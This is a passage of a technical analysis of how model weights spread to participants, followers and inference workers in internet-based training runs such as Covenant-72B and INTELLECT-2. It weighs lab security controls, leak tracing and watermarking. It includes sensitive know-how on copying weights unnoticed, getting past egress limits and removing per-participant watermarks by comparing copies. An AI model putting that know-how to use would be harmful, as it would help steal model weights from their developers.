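where Δ(t) is the average of the accepted messages and α(t) is the outer learning rate. The weights at a later round T therefore follow from those at any earlier round s:

θ(T) = θ(s) − [α(s)Δ(s) + α(s+1)Δ(s+1) + … + α(T−1)Δ(T−1)]

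The right-hand side consists of an old checkpoint and a sum of messages, so anyone who has both can calculate the current weights by subtraction, without using training data or computing gradients. If the starting weights come from a known seed, as CrowdGPT's do, a full record of the accepted updates is enough to reconstruct the model.

To combine the messages, a follower needs three more pieces of information. The first is the list of participants whose messages the validator accepted. Suppose one weight in the checkpoint is 0.500, and four participants then send changes of 0.03, 0, 0.03 and 0.09 for it. If the validator rejects the last participant, the other three changes average 0.02, and with α = 1 the weight becomes 0.480. A follower who didn't know about the rejection would average all four changes and get 0.4625.

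The follower also needs the rule for scaling messages. Covenant-72B's software scaled the accepted messages relative to their median size before averaging them, so that one very large message could not dominate the result.

Finally, the follower needs the outer learning rate for each round. Covenant AI used α = 1 for most of the run and lowered it to 0.65 after about 110,000 inner steps, when the loss had begun to level off. If the accepted changes in a later round again average 0.02, the weight in the example moves by 0.013, to 0.467. The inner learning rate changed far more often, but a follower can ignore it because the participants' messages already include its effect.

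None of this could be kept secret from participants, because each had to apply the same update to stay in sync. The validator therefore broadcast the list of accepted participants to the network, and every node's software needed the scaling rule and the learning rate.

Following a run takes much less hardware than joining it. A follower needs no data-center chips and no memory for gradients or optimizer state. An ordinary server can unpack the messages, average them and subtract the result from the stored weights. If the run uses DiLoCo's usual momentum, the follower also has to keep the running total u, which can be calculated from the same updates and the value of u at the checkpoint.

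Small errors do little harm. If the follower starts from a checkpoint with rounded weights, the rounding error doesn't grow with later updates, provided the follower subtracts them at full precision. A missed message also causes a fixed error, which lasts until the follower loads a new checkpoint. A follower who can see the sample weights that participants send for the sync check can use them to test the reconstructed copy.

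The updates end when the shared training ends. Covenant AI fine-tuned the base model offline to turn it into a chat assistant, so someone following the updates would have had the complete base model but not the chat version.

### How much data a follower needs

Covenant-72B has 72,747,327,488 weights, and Lidin and colleagues published the settings that determine the size of the messages participants sent. From each chunk of 4,096 entries, a participant sent 64. Each entry sent took 14 bits, 2 for its rounded value and 12 for its position in the chunk (2¹² = 4,096).

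| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 72.7 billion × 16 bits | 145 GB |
| Entries in one message | 72.7 billion ÷ 64 | 1.14 billion |
| One participant's message | 1.14 billion × 14 bits | 2.0 GB |
| All accepted messages in an average round | 16.9 × 2.0 GB | 34 GB |
| One day of rounds | 68 × 34 GB | 2.3 TB |
| The whole run | 6,190 × 34 GB | 208 TB |

An uncompressed update at 32 bits per entry would be 291 GB, about 146 times the size of one message, which agrees with the compression ratio in the report. The timings fit less well. Lidin and colleagues give an average of 70 seconds for all communication in a round, with uploads of at most 110 megabits per second, but uploading 2 GB at that speed takes almost two and a half minutes. Perhaps the connections were faster than stated, or the messages were smaller than the settings imply.

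The daily figure in the table assumes that each round has 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication. To keep up, a follower would have needed to download about 210 megabits per second around the clock, which a good home connection can handle. Five rounds of messages add up to more data than a complete checkpoint, so someone who fell five rounds behind, which is less than two hours, would have caught up faster by downloading a current checkpoint, if one was available.

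Catching up required much less downloading in Gauntlet's earlier run. The last step before each update reduced the combined change to a plus or minus sign for each weight, which can be stored in one bit. For a 1.2B model, that is about 150 MB per round, compared with 2.4 GB for the weights at two bytes each. A node could therefore catch up on 16 rounds by downloading as much data as one checkpoint, so the project could save checkpoints only occasionally.

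The messages matter most to an outsider when checkpoints are old or private. Covenant AI put its first checkpoint on Hugging Face while training was still under way and promised more, so the starting point for a follower was public, and the updates would have supplied the rest. (In reinforcement learning, volunteers don't have to reconstruct anything, because a run such as INTELLECT-2 sends them the updated weights directly, as Jaghouar and colleagues describe.)

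### Who can read the updates

Whether an outsider can follow a run depends on how its nodes share updates. In INTELLECT-1, the nodes passed partial sums around a ring inside the VPN until each had the average. Someone outside the VPN would have seen only encrypted traffic. In Psyche, clients announce their results to one another and download them over encrypted connections. In both runs, every admitted node received the updates, but an outsider would have had to get into the network or wait for a published checkpoint.

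Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their messages to buckets at the cloud company Cloudflare, and the others downloaded them from there. This way, participants didn't have to open their firewalls to strangers, Cloudflare recorded when each message arrived, and a validator could collect the messages at its own pace.

The report on the 72B run states that all participants on the network could see the buckets' locations and had to supply credentials for them. According to the 2025 paper, participants in the earlier run posted the read keys on a public blockchain. If Covenant-72B handled its keys in the same way, anyone could have downloaded the updates without registering. If it limited the keys to registered participants, an outsider could have registered without approval and then downloaded the updates. A registered participant who never submitted useful work would have earned nothing but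 could still have read the buckets.

Participants in Gauntlet can read one another's messages, so one could copy someone else's update, upload it before the round closed and collect payment for it. Lidin and colleagues dealt with this by assigning each participant different training data and checking whether the participant's update helped more on that data than on a random sample. This check discourages people from submitting a copied update as their own work, but it doesn't stop them from applying the update to a copy of the weights.

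Participants owned their buckets and could delete old messages, so an onlooker who wanted a complete record would have had to download each round's messages while they were available or find someone who had kept them.

### Validators

Gauntlet's validators also have the full weights, although they train nothing. To score an update, a validator measures how much it improves the model:

score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

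L is the loss on a small sample of text D, Δ is the participant's update, and β sets how much of it to apply in the test. If the loss is 2.310 before the update and 2.304 after it, the score is 0.006. The validator has to run the whole model to compute either loss, so it needs the complete weights, and they must be current for the comparison to be valid.

In the 1.2B run, the validators could test five participants per round in this way, so they rotated through the participants and combined each one's results into a long-term rating. Bittensor allows several validators to score the same participants and combines their scores so that no single validator controls the payments. Each additional validator also has a copy of the model.

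The validator with the highest stake also tells newcomers where to find the checkpoint. Its stake gives it a reason to score honestly, since it can lose tokens for faulty or dishonest work. But keeping a private copy of the weights doesn't affect the scores, so other validators would have nothing to detect or penalize.

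## How reinforcement learning sends weights to inference workers

Reinforcement learning over the internet sends the weights even to inference workers, machines that answer problems but never compute an update. This can spread a model much further than pre-training does. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes in INTELLECT-2, a reinforcement learning run. Among pre-training runs, INTELLECT-1 had 30 providers and Covenant-72B had at least 70 participants.

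### Why workers need a recent copy

In INTELLECT-2's training method, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times. A program gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every wrong one a reward of 0, then subtracts the group's average from each reward to get a score. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make the answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

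An inference worker runs the text through every layer of the model to generate each token, so it needs all the weights. The weights also have to be fairly recent, because an old version makes mistakes that the current model no longer makes, and correcting them again helps little.

A coordinator could keep the weights on its own servers and let volunteers do other work. In *AgentJet* (2026), for example, servers hold the model and its optimizer, while client machines run agents, which are programs that use the model to carry out tasks. But if the servers also generate all the text, the volunteers save the coordinator little computation. In INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had volunteers generate the answers, which took about four times as much computation as updating the model.

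Running a model also takes much less memory than training it. INTELLECT-2's 32 billion weights take up 62 GB in the two-byte format the workers used, while training a model of that size takes about 512 GB. At the launch, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that a machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough to contribute. Far more people can therefore receive a copy of the weights than could help pre-train the same model.

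### One round of INTELLECT-2

In their technical report, Jaghouar and colleagues describe a cycle that links a trusted training cluster, a set of relay servers, the volunteers' workers and trusted validators:

1. The trainer takes 4,096 accepted answers, 16 for each of 256 problems, and makes eight updates to the model with 512 answers each. This took 21 to 22 minutes.
2. SHARDCAST, Prime Intellect's software for distributing large files, splits the new weight file into pieces called shards.
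3. Relay servers download the shards and pass them on immediately, so a worker can start its download before the relay has the whole file. Each worker estimates how fast and reliable the relays are and spreads its requests among them, favoring the better ones. Sending a new version to all workers took 14 minutes on average, or about 590 megabits per second.
4. The worker reassembles the file and compares its SHA-256 checksum with the trainer's. If they differ, it discards the file and tries the next version, because a second download of the same one would probably finish too late to be useful.
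5. The worker loads the weights, asks a server which training step needs answers, and generates some. A formula based on its address, the step and its number of earlier submissions determines which problems it gets, so it can't pick easy ones.
6. The worker uploads its answers, and validators check a random sample of the submissions. The trainer uses the accepted files in a later round.

The validators use TOPLOC to check that a worker ran the right model. With each answer, the worker sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations from generating it. A validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model and compares the results. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the validator can process all the tokens at once. TOPLOC can also detect a worker that saves memory by running a compressed version of the model. Workers therefore had good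 reason to load exactly the weights that the trainer sent.

While the workers download one version of the weights and answer problems with it, the trainer produces the next. The answers therefore come from weights at least two steps old. For example, the trainer might update version 10 using answers that workers wrote with version 8. In a test on a 1.5B model, a lag of up to four steps did not hurt learning.

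### Who could join

Anyone could install the worker software. It checked the machine's graphics cards, memory, storage and connection, but not who owned it. It also registered the machine on a public ledger and sent its IP address and hardware details to a discovery service. A central program, the orchestrator, regularly looked for new machines and sent each a signed invitation, which made it an active worker. The invitations protected the orchestrator from attack, since workers didn't need to know its address in advance.

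The relay servers' firewall accepted traffic only from active workers, so an outsider had to register a suitable machine before downloading the weights. According to Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2 Release* (2025), a worker that submitted an invalid file lost its place in the pool but kept the versions it had already downloaded. As in Psyche, a newcomer received the weights before contributing anything.

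The software stored the weights in a folder that survived restarts so that a worker would not have to download 62 GB again after every crash. A copy therefore stayed on the volunteer's disk as part of normal operation.

The 800 nodes probably had far fewer than 800 owners. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 contributors, most of them by online handle, though the list may not be complete.

### Every version is another full release

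A trainer that finishes a step every 22 minutes produces about 65 versions of the weights a day. A worker that downloads them all receives about 4 terabytes a day, and sending one version to 800 workers takes about 50 terabytes of traffic. Each version is a complete model that works without the earlier ones.

SHARDCAST's relays kept only the last five versions of the weights, because this saved disk space and the trainer usually rejected answers from older versions. This limited what a latecomer could download, but workers could save as many versions as they had room for.

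The lag gives the coordinator little protection. The coordinator can withhold the last few versions of the weights, because it needs no more answers after the final update, but the workers' newest copy is then only a few steps behind the final model. INTELLECT-2's learning rate was 0.0000003, so a few steps changed the weights very little.

A coordinator can also send out new versions less often. *ECHO-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the maximum lag, S, as a setting and by default sends out the weights every S − 1 updates. In tests on an 8B model, training stayed stable up to S = 6 but broke down at S = 11. With S = 6, workers would receive every fifth version, which reduces traffic but still gives them a recent copy of the model.

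ECHO-2 also relies on the workers to distribute the weights. The trainer sends the file in pieces to the first worker in each of several chains, and each worker passes each piece to the next worker as it arrives. If the trainer can upload 1 gigabit per second and each worker can handle 100 megabits, the system forms about ten chains. Prime Intellect decided against direct transfers between workers, partly because they would have revealed the volunteers' IP addresses to one another.

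### What was new in the copies

Because the starting model, QwQ-32B, was already public, INTELLECT-2's broadcasts newly exposed only the improvement from training, and that was small:

| Test | QwQ-32B | INTELLECT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 66.1 | 67.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 66.3 | 66.8 |
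| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.4 | 81.5 |

Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the modest gains to QwQ-32B's extensive earlier reinforcement learning. They think training only on mathematics and code probably caused the drop on IFEval.

If the starting model had been secret, the exposure would have been much greater. SHARDCAST sent the whole weight file, so the first broadcast would have given every worker that model, including everything it had learned in expensive pre-training, before any worker had returned an answer.

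### Smaller broadcasts in 2026

Newer systems send much less data, but their workers still end up with the full model. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes grail, a system that trained 7B models over the public internet with anonymous volunteers. Its trainer sends only the weights that have changed since the last version.

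This works because the workers use rounded weights. The trainer stores each weight in four bytes, but the workers use a two-byte format called BF16, which has only about 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight near 0.02 typically has to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. If each update moves it by 0.000003, that takes about 20 updates in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

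Grail's trainer therefore sends a patch, which is a list of weight positions and their new values. The worker overwrites those weights in its own copy and uses a checksum to confirm that the result matches the trainer's rounded weights exactly. Patches averaged 108 MB, compared with 14 GB for the full model. At the run's connection speed of about 400 megabits per second, a patch takes around two seconds to send and a full copy nearly five minutes.

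The smaller files also make it easier to keep every version. Grail synchronized about every six minutes, or 240 times a day. A day's patches come to about 26 GB, while full copies would take up 3.4 TB. As with Covenant-72B's updates, anyone with the starting model and an unbroken series of patches can reconstruct any version. Grail's starting models, from the Qwen2.5 family, were already public, so the patches again exposed only the improvement. The improvement was larger this time, with scores on held-out mathematics and programming problems rising by about 50 percentage points.

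*AuroraRL* (2026) also sends only the changes, through regional relays to machines at several cloud providers, and allows a lag of just one step.

Li, Ju and Voigt (2026), in *Train High, Ship Low*, go further and send compressed gradients. Their method, HiLo, leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Each worker applies the same gradient with the same optimizer as the trainer, so it ends up with the same adapter. In tests on small models, the compressed gradients were as small as 1.6% of the adapter's size, with little loss of accuracy. But each worker also needs a copy of the adapter's optimizer state, whereas INTELLECT-2's workers never received any optimizer state.

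### INTELLECT-3 stayed in one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next large model on a single cluster instead of using volunteers. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports that training of the 106B model started from the open GLM-4.5-Air base model and ran for two months on 512 NVIDIA H200 chips. The trainer and the inference servers ran on separate chips but shared a fast internal network. The servers could load new weights partway through an answer, so different parts of an answer might come from different versions of the model.

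Unlike INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 was not trained over the internet. No outside workers received its weights during the run, though Prime Intellect published the finished model afterward. At two bytes per weight, each version would have been a 212 GB file, which would take about 48 minutes to send at INTELLECT-2's average broadcast speed.

### Sharing answers instead of weights

Gensyn's RL Swarm sends no weights, because each participant trains a separate model. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, SAPO. In each round, a node answers some problems with its own model and shares a selection of them as plain text, along with the reference solutions and instructions for checking answers. It then combines some of its own answers with some from other nodes, scores them all, and updates its model as if it had written every one.

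No node needs another node's weights, and the models can differ in size and architecture. Gensyn didn't need the weights either in a public trial with thousands of nodes, because its evaluation server sent each node problems and scored the replies.

The problems and answers that a node shares are not private, and other models can learn some of its model's skills from them even if its weights stay secret. In early experiments, Amico and colleagues gave the models a separate reward for correct formatting, but dropped it because the right format spread through the group almost immediately. A node can choose which answers to share, but it must share some to contribute to the group.

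The evidence that sharing helps is mixed. In a controlled test with eight 0.5B models, nodes that took half of their training examples from others earned 94% more total reward than nodes that trained alone. Part of that gain may come from filtering, since nodes could discard uninformative answers from the shared pool, while those training alone had to use everything they produced. Taking three-quarters of the examples from others worked less well and made learning unstable. In the public trial, sharing helped Qwen2.5 0.5B models, but the stronger Qwen3 0.6B models did about as well alone.

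RL Swarm also differs from INTELLECT-2 in that it produces many separate models, with no shared model for a coordinator to publish or sell. Each participant has to train a whole model on their own hardware, often a consumer machine such as a MacBook, so Amico and colleagues concentrated on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

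## Why the usual defences against weight theft do not work here

Companies that sell access to closed models use a fairly standard set of defenses to keep others from copying the weights. These defenses assume that the company controls every machine that holds the weights. In a training run over the internet, the people most able to copy the weights own the machines, so most of these defenses fail.

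### How a closed laboratory protects its weights

Many policy discussions start from a 2024 report on securing model weights by RAND, a nonprofit American research organization. RAND interviewed 32 experts, most of them from AI companies, government and the security industry, and compiled 38 ways to steal weights, from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. It described five levels of security, each for a stronger class of attacker. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal groups and disgruntled employees, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought nobody could reach level 5 at the time.

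At level 2, a company gathers all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored servers and keeps them off local devices. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other controls, and lists extra, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft. At level 3, the first that covers insiders, the company cuts the number of people with access to the weights and makes them use software that is hard to copy the weights from. Most work with a model doesn't require reading the weights, since a researcher can send it text and study the answers. Some of the experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access, while others thought this limit unnecessary or unworkable.

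The laboratories' documents describe similar measures. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a stricter internal standard, ASL-3, it announced more than 100 security controls. According to the accompanying report, an employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. By February 2026, Anthropic also had technical controls against writing weights to storage outside its perimeter and required holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists encryption, approval by several people, detailed logs, rate-limited access and staff screening. OpenAI also runs its models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing traffic by default.

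Anthropic's limits on outgoing traffic are less conventional, because they use the size of the weights as a defence. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and the secure environment can send out at most 10 megabytes per second, a thief using the whole allowance would need more than two days to get the file out, and the unusual traffic could expose them long before that. Anthropic called its first version preliminary and hoped to lower the limits over time. The limits were still among the ten main controls in its August 2026 risk report, according to the security blog ai.rud.is (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work.

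In May 2025, Anthropic changed its policy to exclude "sophisticated insiders" from the people that ASL-3 has to stop. The August 2026 report still excluded them, as ai.rud.is notes. Anthropic defines them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anyone with a replica on their own machine would meet this definition. So Anthropic, with about 5% of its staff in security roles, does not promise to stop someone with the access that an internet run gives every participant.

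### When the copier owns the machine

The owner of a node can take the weights without breaking into anything, because the training software saves them to the node's disk. The owner can copy the file to another drive or, on a rented virtual machine, save a snapshot of the whole disk. At 1 gigabyte per second, which a good solid-state drive can manage, copying Covenant-72B's 145 GB takes less than two and a half minutes. The copying sends nothing over the network, and the GPUs keep training while the node sends the same updates as it otherwise would.

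Coordinators check whether a node is online and whether its work is good, but a participant who copies the weights and keeps working passes both checks. A coordinator could add software that logs every access to the weights, but training reads them constantly, so one more read would hardly stand out. The machine's owner also controls the operating system and can alter the log, or shut the machine down and use another computer to copy its disk.

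Two-person approval works in a laboratory because a thief needs an accomplice. If each employee has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, and their decisions are independent, the chance that two particular employees are both willing is 1 in 10,000. The owner of a node can steal the weights alone. The coordinator can decide who joins, but after that the node uses the weights at every step, so nobody can approve each use separately. Time limits do little because the copy on a node's disk still works after the coordinator stops sending updates.

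A hardened interface is no more practical. It protects weights by letting people use a model without reading it, but training nodes and inference workers both have to read every weight. (Hardware that keeps the weights encrypted even from the machine's owner would change this, at a price.)

Limits on outgoing traffic do little to stop theft because the machine's owner controls the connection and can carry the file out on a portable drive. Even if every copy had to leave over the internet, training produces much the same traffic as a theft. Each Covenant-72B participant uploaded about 2 GB every 21 minutes. If a limit allowed twice that much, a participant could use the spare half to send out the entire model in just over a day. In INTELLECT-1, a node sent each newcomer a complete checkpoint of about 160 GB, so an alarm for transfers the size of the model would have gone off every time a newcomer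 joined.

Vetting helps somewhat, but only in whitelisted runs. A coordinator can turn away strangers, prefer companies with a reputation to lose and make them sign contracts. In practice, a whitelist may protect the training more than the weights. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes an early run in which approved volunteers trained a 72.5-million-parameter language model. The run relied on the volunteers to compute their gradients correctly, and each had a copy of the weights.

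In a permissionless run, participants cannot be vetted, and expelling them achieves little because, as Long and colleagues point out, an attacker can leave and come back as a new participant. They were concerned with pipelines, where an attacker has to rejoin several times to collect all the stages, but when each participant holds a full replica, an attacker gets all the weights by joining once.

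An honest owner can also lose the weights to someone else. The owner's employees or a hosting company's staff may have access to the machine, and hackers can attack it over the internet. RAND's list of attacks applies to every node separately, and a thief can pick the weakest node. Level 5 would keep weights on a network with no outside connection except for production use, which is impossible for a node that trains over the internet. Closed laboratories sometimes put weights on other companies' machines, but Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs, penetration tests and protection against insiders. Unlike a large cloud provider, a volunteer with four gaming graphics cards can't meet these terms.

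### Tracing a leaked copy

A coordinator that can't prevent copying might still deter people by finding out who leaked a file, but identical replicas make this difficult. After each outer step in DiLoCo, all nodes have the same weights, so a leaked copy from that moment matches everyone's. A coordinator that archives its checkpoints can work out which round the file came from, but the suspects still include every node in that round, any validators and anyone following the updates from outside.

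A copy taken between exchanges is easier to trace because each replica has been training on different text. In the earlier example with four nodes, only the second ended its inner steps with a weight of 0.48, so a leaked file with 0.48 in that position would point to that node. The last two nodes have the same value for this weight, but they would differ on many others.

To use these differences, the coordinator needs a record of what each node changed. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their messages separately, so anyone who saved them could compare them with a leaked file, although each message covered only one weight in 64. INTELLECT-1's nodes passed partial sums around a ring, and the software did not need to store each node's contribution. A coordinator might also test the leaked model on each participant's assigned text, because the model should do slightly better on text it had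 just trained on. Covenant-72B's scoring used the same principle to detect copied updates.

These methods catch only a careless leaker, because a DiLoCo node also stores the shared weights from the last exchange, and a leaked copy of those weights does not reveal which node it came from.

In Psyche and NoLoCo, the replicas never match exactly, so a leaked copy might resemble one participant's more than the others'. But to compare them, a coordinator would need a recent copy of each participant's weights. The comparison is even harder in Psyche because a newcomer can download different layers from different clients.

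### Watermarks for individual participants

Another approach is to make the copies different on purpose. Researchers have studied this in federated learning, where a server repeatedly sends a model to clients, such as hospitals or phones, and combines the changes they make using their private data. Each client receives a working model, so any of them could leak it.

An early scheme, *Who Leaked the Model?* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2023), watermarks each client's copy by giving it a hidden reaction to its own set of test inputs, called triggers. The owner tries every client's triggers on a suspicious model and identifies the leaker as the client whose triggers work best. The server has to keep these watermarks separate when it combines the clients' work. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reserves part of each client's model for its watermark,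 and the server averages only the rest.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EmbTracker*, adapt the idea to language models. They put the mark in the embedding table, which has one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary:

1. The server picks a trigger word and trains only that word's row until the word reliably produces a preset output, such as a particular phrase at the end of an answer.
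2. It assigns each client a different trigger word, based on the client's digital signature.
3. Before sending a client its copy, the server puts the trained row in the place of that client's word. In Llama 2 7B, this changes 4,096 numbers out of about 7 billion.
4. To trace a leak, the server sends the suspicious model prompts that contain each client's word and counts how often the preset output appears.

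The last step works through an ordinary chat interface, so the server doesn't need the leaked file. In tests with ten clients on 11 datasets, the right client's word produced the preset output 95% to 100% of the time, while other clients' words did so less than 10% of the time. Accuracy on the main task mostly stayed within one or two percentage points. The marks also withstood attempts to remove them. After further fine-tuning, the success rate was above or close to 90% in almost all cases. It stayed high when Zhao and colleagues zeroed up to 30% of the weights, and when an attacker added a second mark by the same method.

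These results don't apply directly to pre-training over the internet. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the clients trained only small add-on modules and left the embedding table frozen, so their training didn't change the mark. Pre-training updates the whole table, and in a trillion tokens of text even rare words appear often enough for their rows to change. Someone who fine-tuned every weight of a leaked model could also change the marked row, though it might change very little if its word never appeared in the new text.

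Whether marks survive averaging depends on what the nodes average. Suppose a weight is 0.500 and the coordinator marks four copies by changing it to 0.504, 0.496, 0.502 and 0.498. If the nodes average their weights, as in standard federated learning, they all get 0.500 and the marks disappear. DiLoCo nodes average only their changes. If the combined update lowers the weight by 0.030, the copies become 0.474, 0.466, 0.472 and 0.468, so the marks remain. In principle, a mark could survive DiLoCo's outer steps, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this kind of training. A coordinator would also have to change how nodes join, because when an INTELLECT-1 node sent its weights to a newcomer, the newcomer would have received the sender's mark too.

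Watermarks suit reinforcement learning better, because a trusted trainer sends out the weights and the workers don't alter them. But INTELLECT-2's relays passed the same file to all workers, which kept distribution fast. To give each worker a different watermark, the trainer would have had to prepare a separate 62 GB file for each one at every step. It couldn't send everyone the same unmarked file and then add the watermarks in a small patch, because a worker could keep the unmarked file.

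The biggest weakness is that participants can compare copies. Zhao and colleagues assume that clients don't know about the marks and don't work together. But in a run with open-source software, participants could read how the marking works, and in a permissionless run, one person can register two nodes. If those nodes receive marked copies, the embedding tables differ in exactly two rows, one for each trigger word. Each copy still has the original version of the row that the server changed in the other, so someone who holds both copies can restore both rows and remove both marks.

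Even a mark that survives identifies only the copy, which someone other than the node's owner may have taken. The mark is also useful only if the coordinator can query the leaked model, which may never be possible if a participant runs it privately.

### The odds with many owners

One leak is enough to end secrecy, so every owner has to keep the weights secret. If owner i has a probability pᵢ of leaking them, and the owners act independently, the chance of at least one leak is

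1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If every owner has the same probability p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses a 1% chance per owner. The last column gives the risk per owner that would keep the total risk at 1%.

| Owners | Comparable run | Chance of at least one leak | Risk per owner for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | INTELLECT-1, most nodes active at once | 13% | 1 in 1,400 |
| 70 | Covenant-72B, minimum number of participants | 51% | 1 in 7,000 |
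| 1,000 | Somewhat more than INTELLECT-2's 800 nodes | 99.996% | 1 in 100,000 |

The 1% figure is an illustration, because too few cases are public to measure a rate. RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

n should count everyone who has ever had the weights, including those who have left. INTELLECT-1 had at most 14 nodes at a time but 30 providers in all, and counting all 30 raises the chance of a leak from 13% to 26%. But one owner may run many nodes, as probably happened in INTELLECT-2.

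The same arithmetic applies to a laboratory's employees, and it supports the experts who wanted to limit access to a few dozen people. But an employee who tries to steal the weights also has to get past the laboratory's other controls, which should make each person's chance of success much lower.

Owners' risks are not independent, because the owners all run the same training software and one security flaw could expose every machine at once. In the extreme case, either everyone leaks or nobody does, and the chance of a leak stays at 1% however many owners there are. So if each owner's chance is 1%, the table overstates the risk of a leak. But a widespread flaw could also push each owner's chance well above 1%.

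The risk also grows with time. If the 1% is a yearly risk, 70 owners have an 88% chance of at least one leak within three years. The risk continues after training ends because the owners still have their copies.

The table also assumes that all owners are equally likely to leak. If owners act independently, this assumption gives the lowest chance of a leak for a given average risk. Suppose instead that 69 of 70 owners are completely reliable and the last has a 70% chance of leaking. The average risk is still 1%, but the chance of a leak rises from 51% to 70%. Permissionless runs are especially exposed to such uneven risk because anyone who wants the weights can join to get them. If one participant is certain to release a copy, the weights will leak no matter how careful the others are.

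## What an unfinished model is worth to someone who copies it

Someone who copies the weights during a run gets an unfinished model, but it can already be useful. After training on 38% of its text, Covenant-72B did nearly as well on common-sense tests as the finished model. A participant who copied it near the end could have finished training it alone in about a month.

### Why a mid-run model scores below its potential

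A model's loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly, because common patterns of language appear in every batch and rare facts do not. A copy taken midway through a run lacks what the model would have learned from the remaining text, and only more training can add it.

A high learning rate also makes the copy perform worse, but this takes much less compute to fix. Each batch gives a rough estimate of the true gradient, so every step moves the weights partly in a random direction. When the steps are large, the weights bounce around good values without settling.

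Take a model with one weight w and a loss of ½w², so that the best value is 0. The true gradient is w, but each batch gives w + n, where n is random noise with an average of 0 and a variance of σ². One training step is then

w ← w − η(w + n) = (1 − η)w − ηn

After many steps, w moves around 0 with a steady variance V. A further step leaves V unchanged, so V = (1 − η)²V + η²σ², which gives

V = ησ² / (2 − η)

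The average loss is ½V. If σ = 1, it is 0.026 with a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.0025 with a learning rate of 0.01. But training at the lower rate from the start would be slow because, ignoring the noise, halving the distance to the best value takes about 69 steps, compared with about 7 at the higher rate. Developers therefore start with a high rate and finish with a low one. Some lower the rate gradually over the whole run along a cosine curve, while others hold it constant and drop it at the end. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) cites earlier research that found the second method works as well for the same amount of computation.

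Estimates of the gain from lowering the learning rate differ. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a steady 2.45% improvement in loss, though for models that do not write text strictly from left to right. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) tested models with 130 million and 600 million parameters and found that the gain varied with the settings and tended to grow later in training. A lower loss doesn't always mean better benchmark scores. In one comparison in *Don't Pay Attention* (2025), a falling rate brought the loss down from 3.308 to 3.218, but the model trained at a constant rate scored slightly better on benchmarks.

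A copier who has saved several versions of the model can get some of the benefit of lowering the learning rate without any training, by averaging their weights. The random parts of the versions' errors partly cancel, much as batch noise does when nodes average their gradients. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that averaged checkpoints performed about as well as a run whose learning rate had fallen faster. Averaging added little once the rate had come down fully.

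Some developers average checkpoints to produce the model they release. The released version of *Puro-2B* (2026) is the plain average of six late checkpoints, spread over 2.95 billion tokens of training. Covenant-72B covered that many tokens in about six hours, and six copies of its weights would fit on a one-terabyte drive. But averaging checkpoints might help less in a DiLoCo-type run, because each exchange already averages changes from many replicas.

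### Covenant-72B's checkpoints

The checkpoints that Covenant AI published during the run show how the model improved. Templar reported that Checkpoint-One already outperformed INTELLECT-1 and Consilience on every test. The team also compared it with a published checkpoint from a similar stage in the training of K2, a 65B open model trained in a single cluster. Covenant-72B scored higher than K2 on school science questions and slightly lower on two other tests, one of them MMLU.

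The model page *Covenant72B* gives scores for Checkpoint-Two, from after 420 billion tokens. Lidin and colleagues later published scores from just before and just after annealing, the short final stage of pre-training on better data:

| Test (% correct) | Checkpoint-Two, 420B tokens | Before annealing, 1.09T | After annealing, 1.1T | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 53.8 | 56.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
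| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 80.6 | 82.2 | 81.6 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.6 | 44.4 | 44.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 77.1 | 81.4 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 71.4 | 75.7 | 75.9 | 80.4 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 47.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

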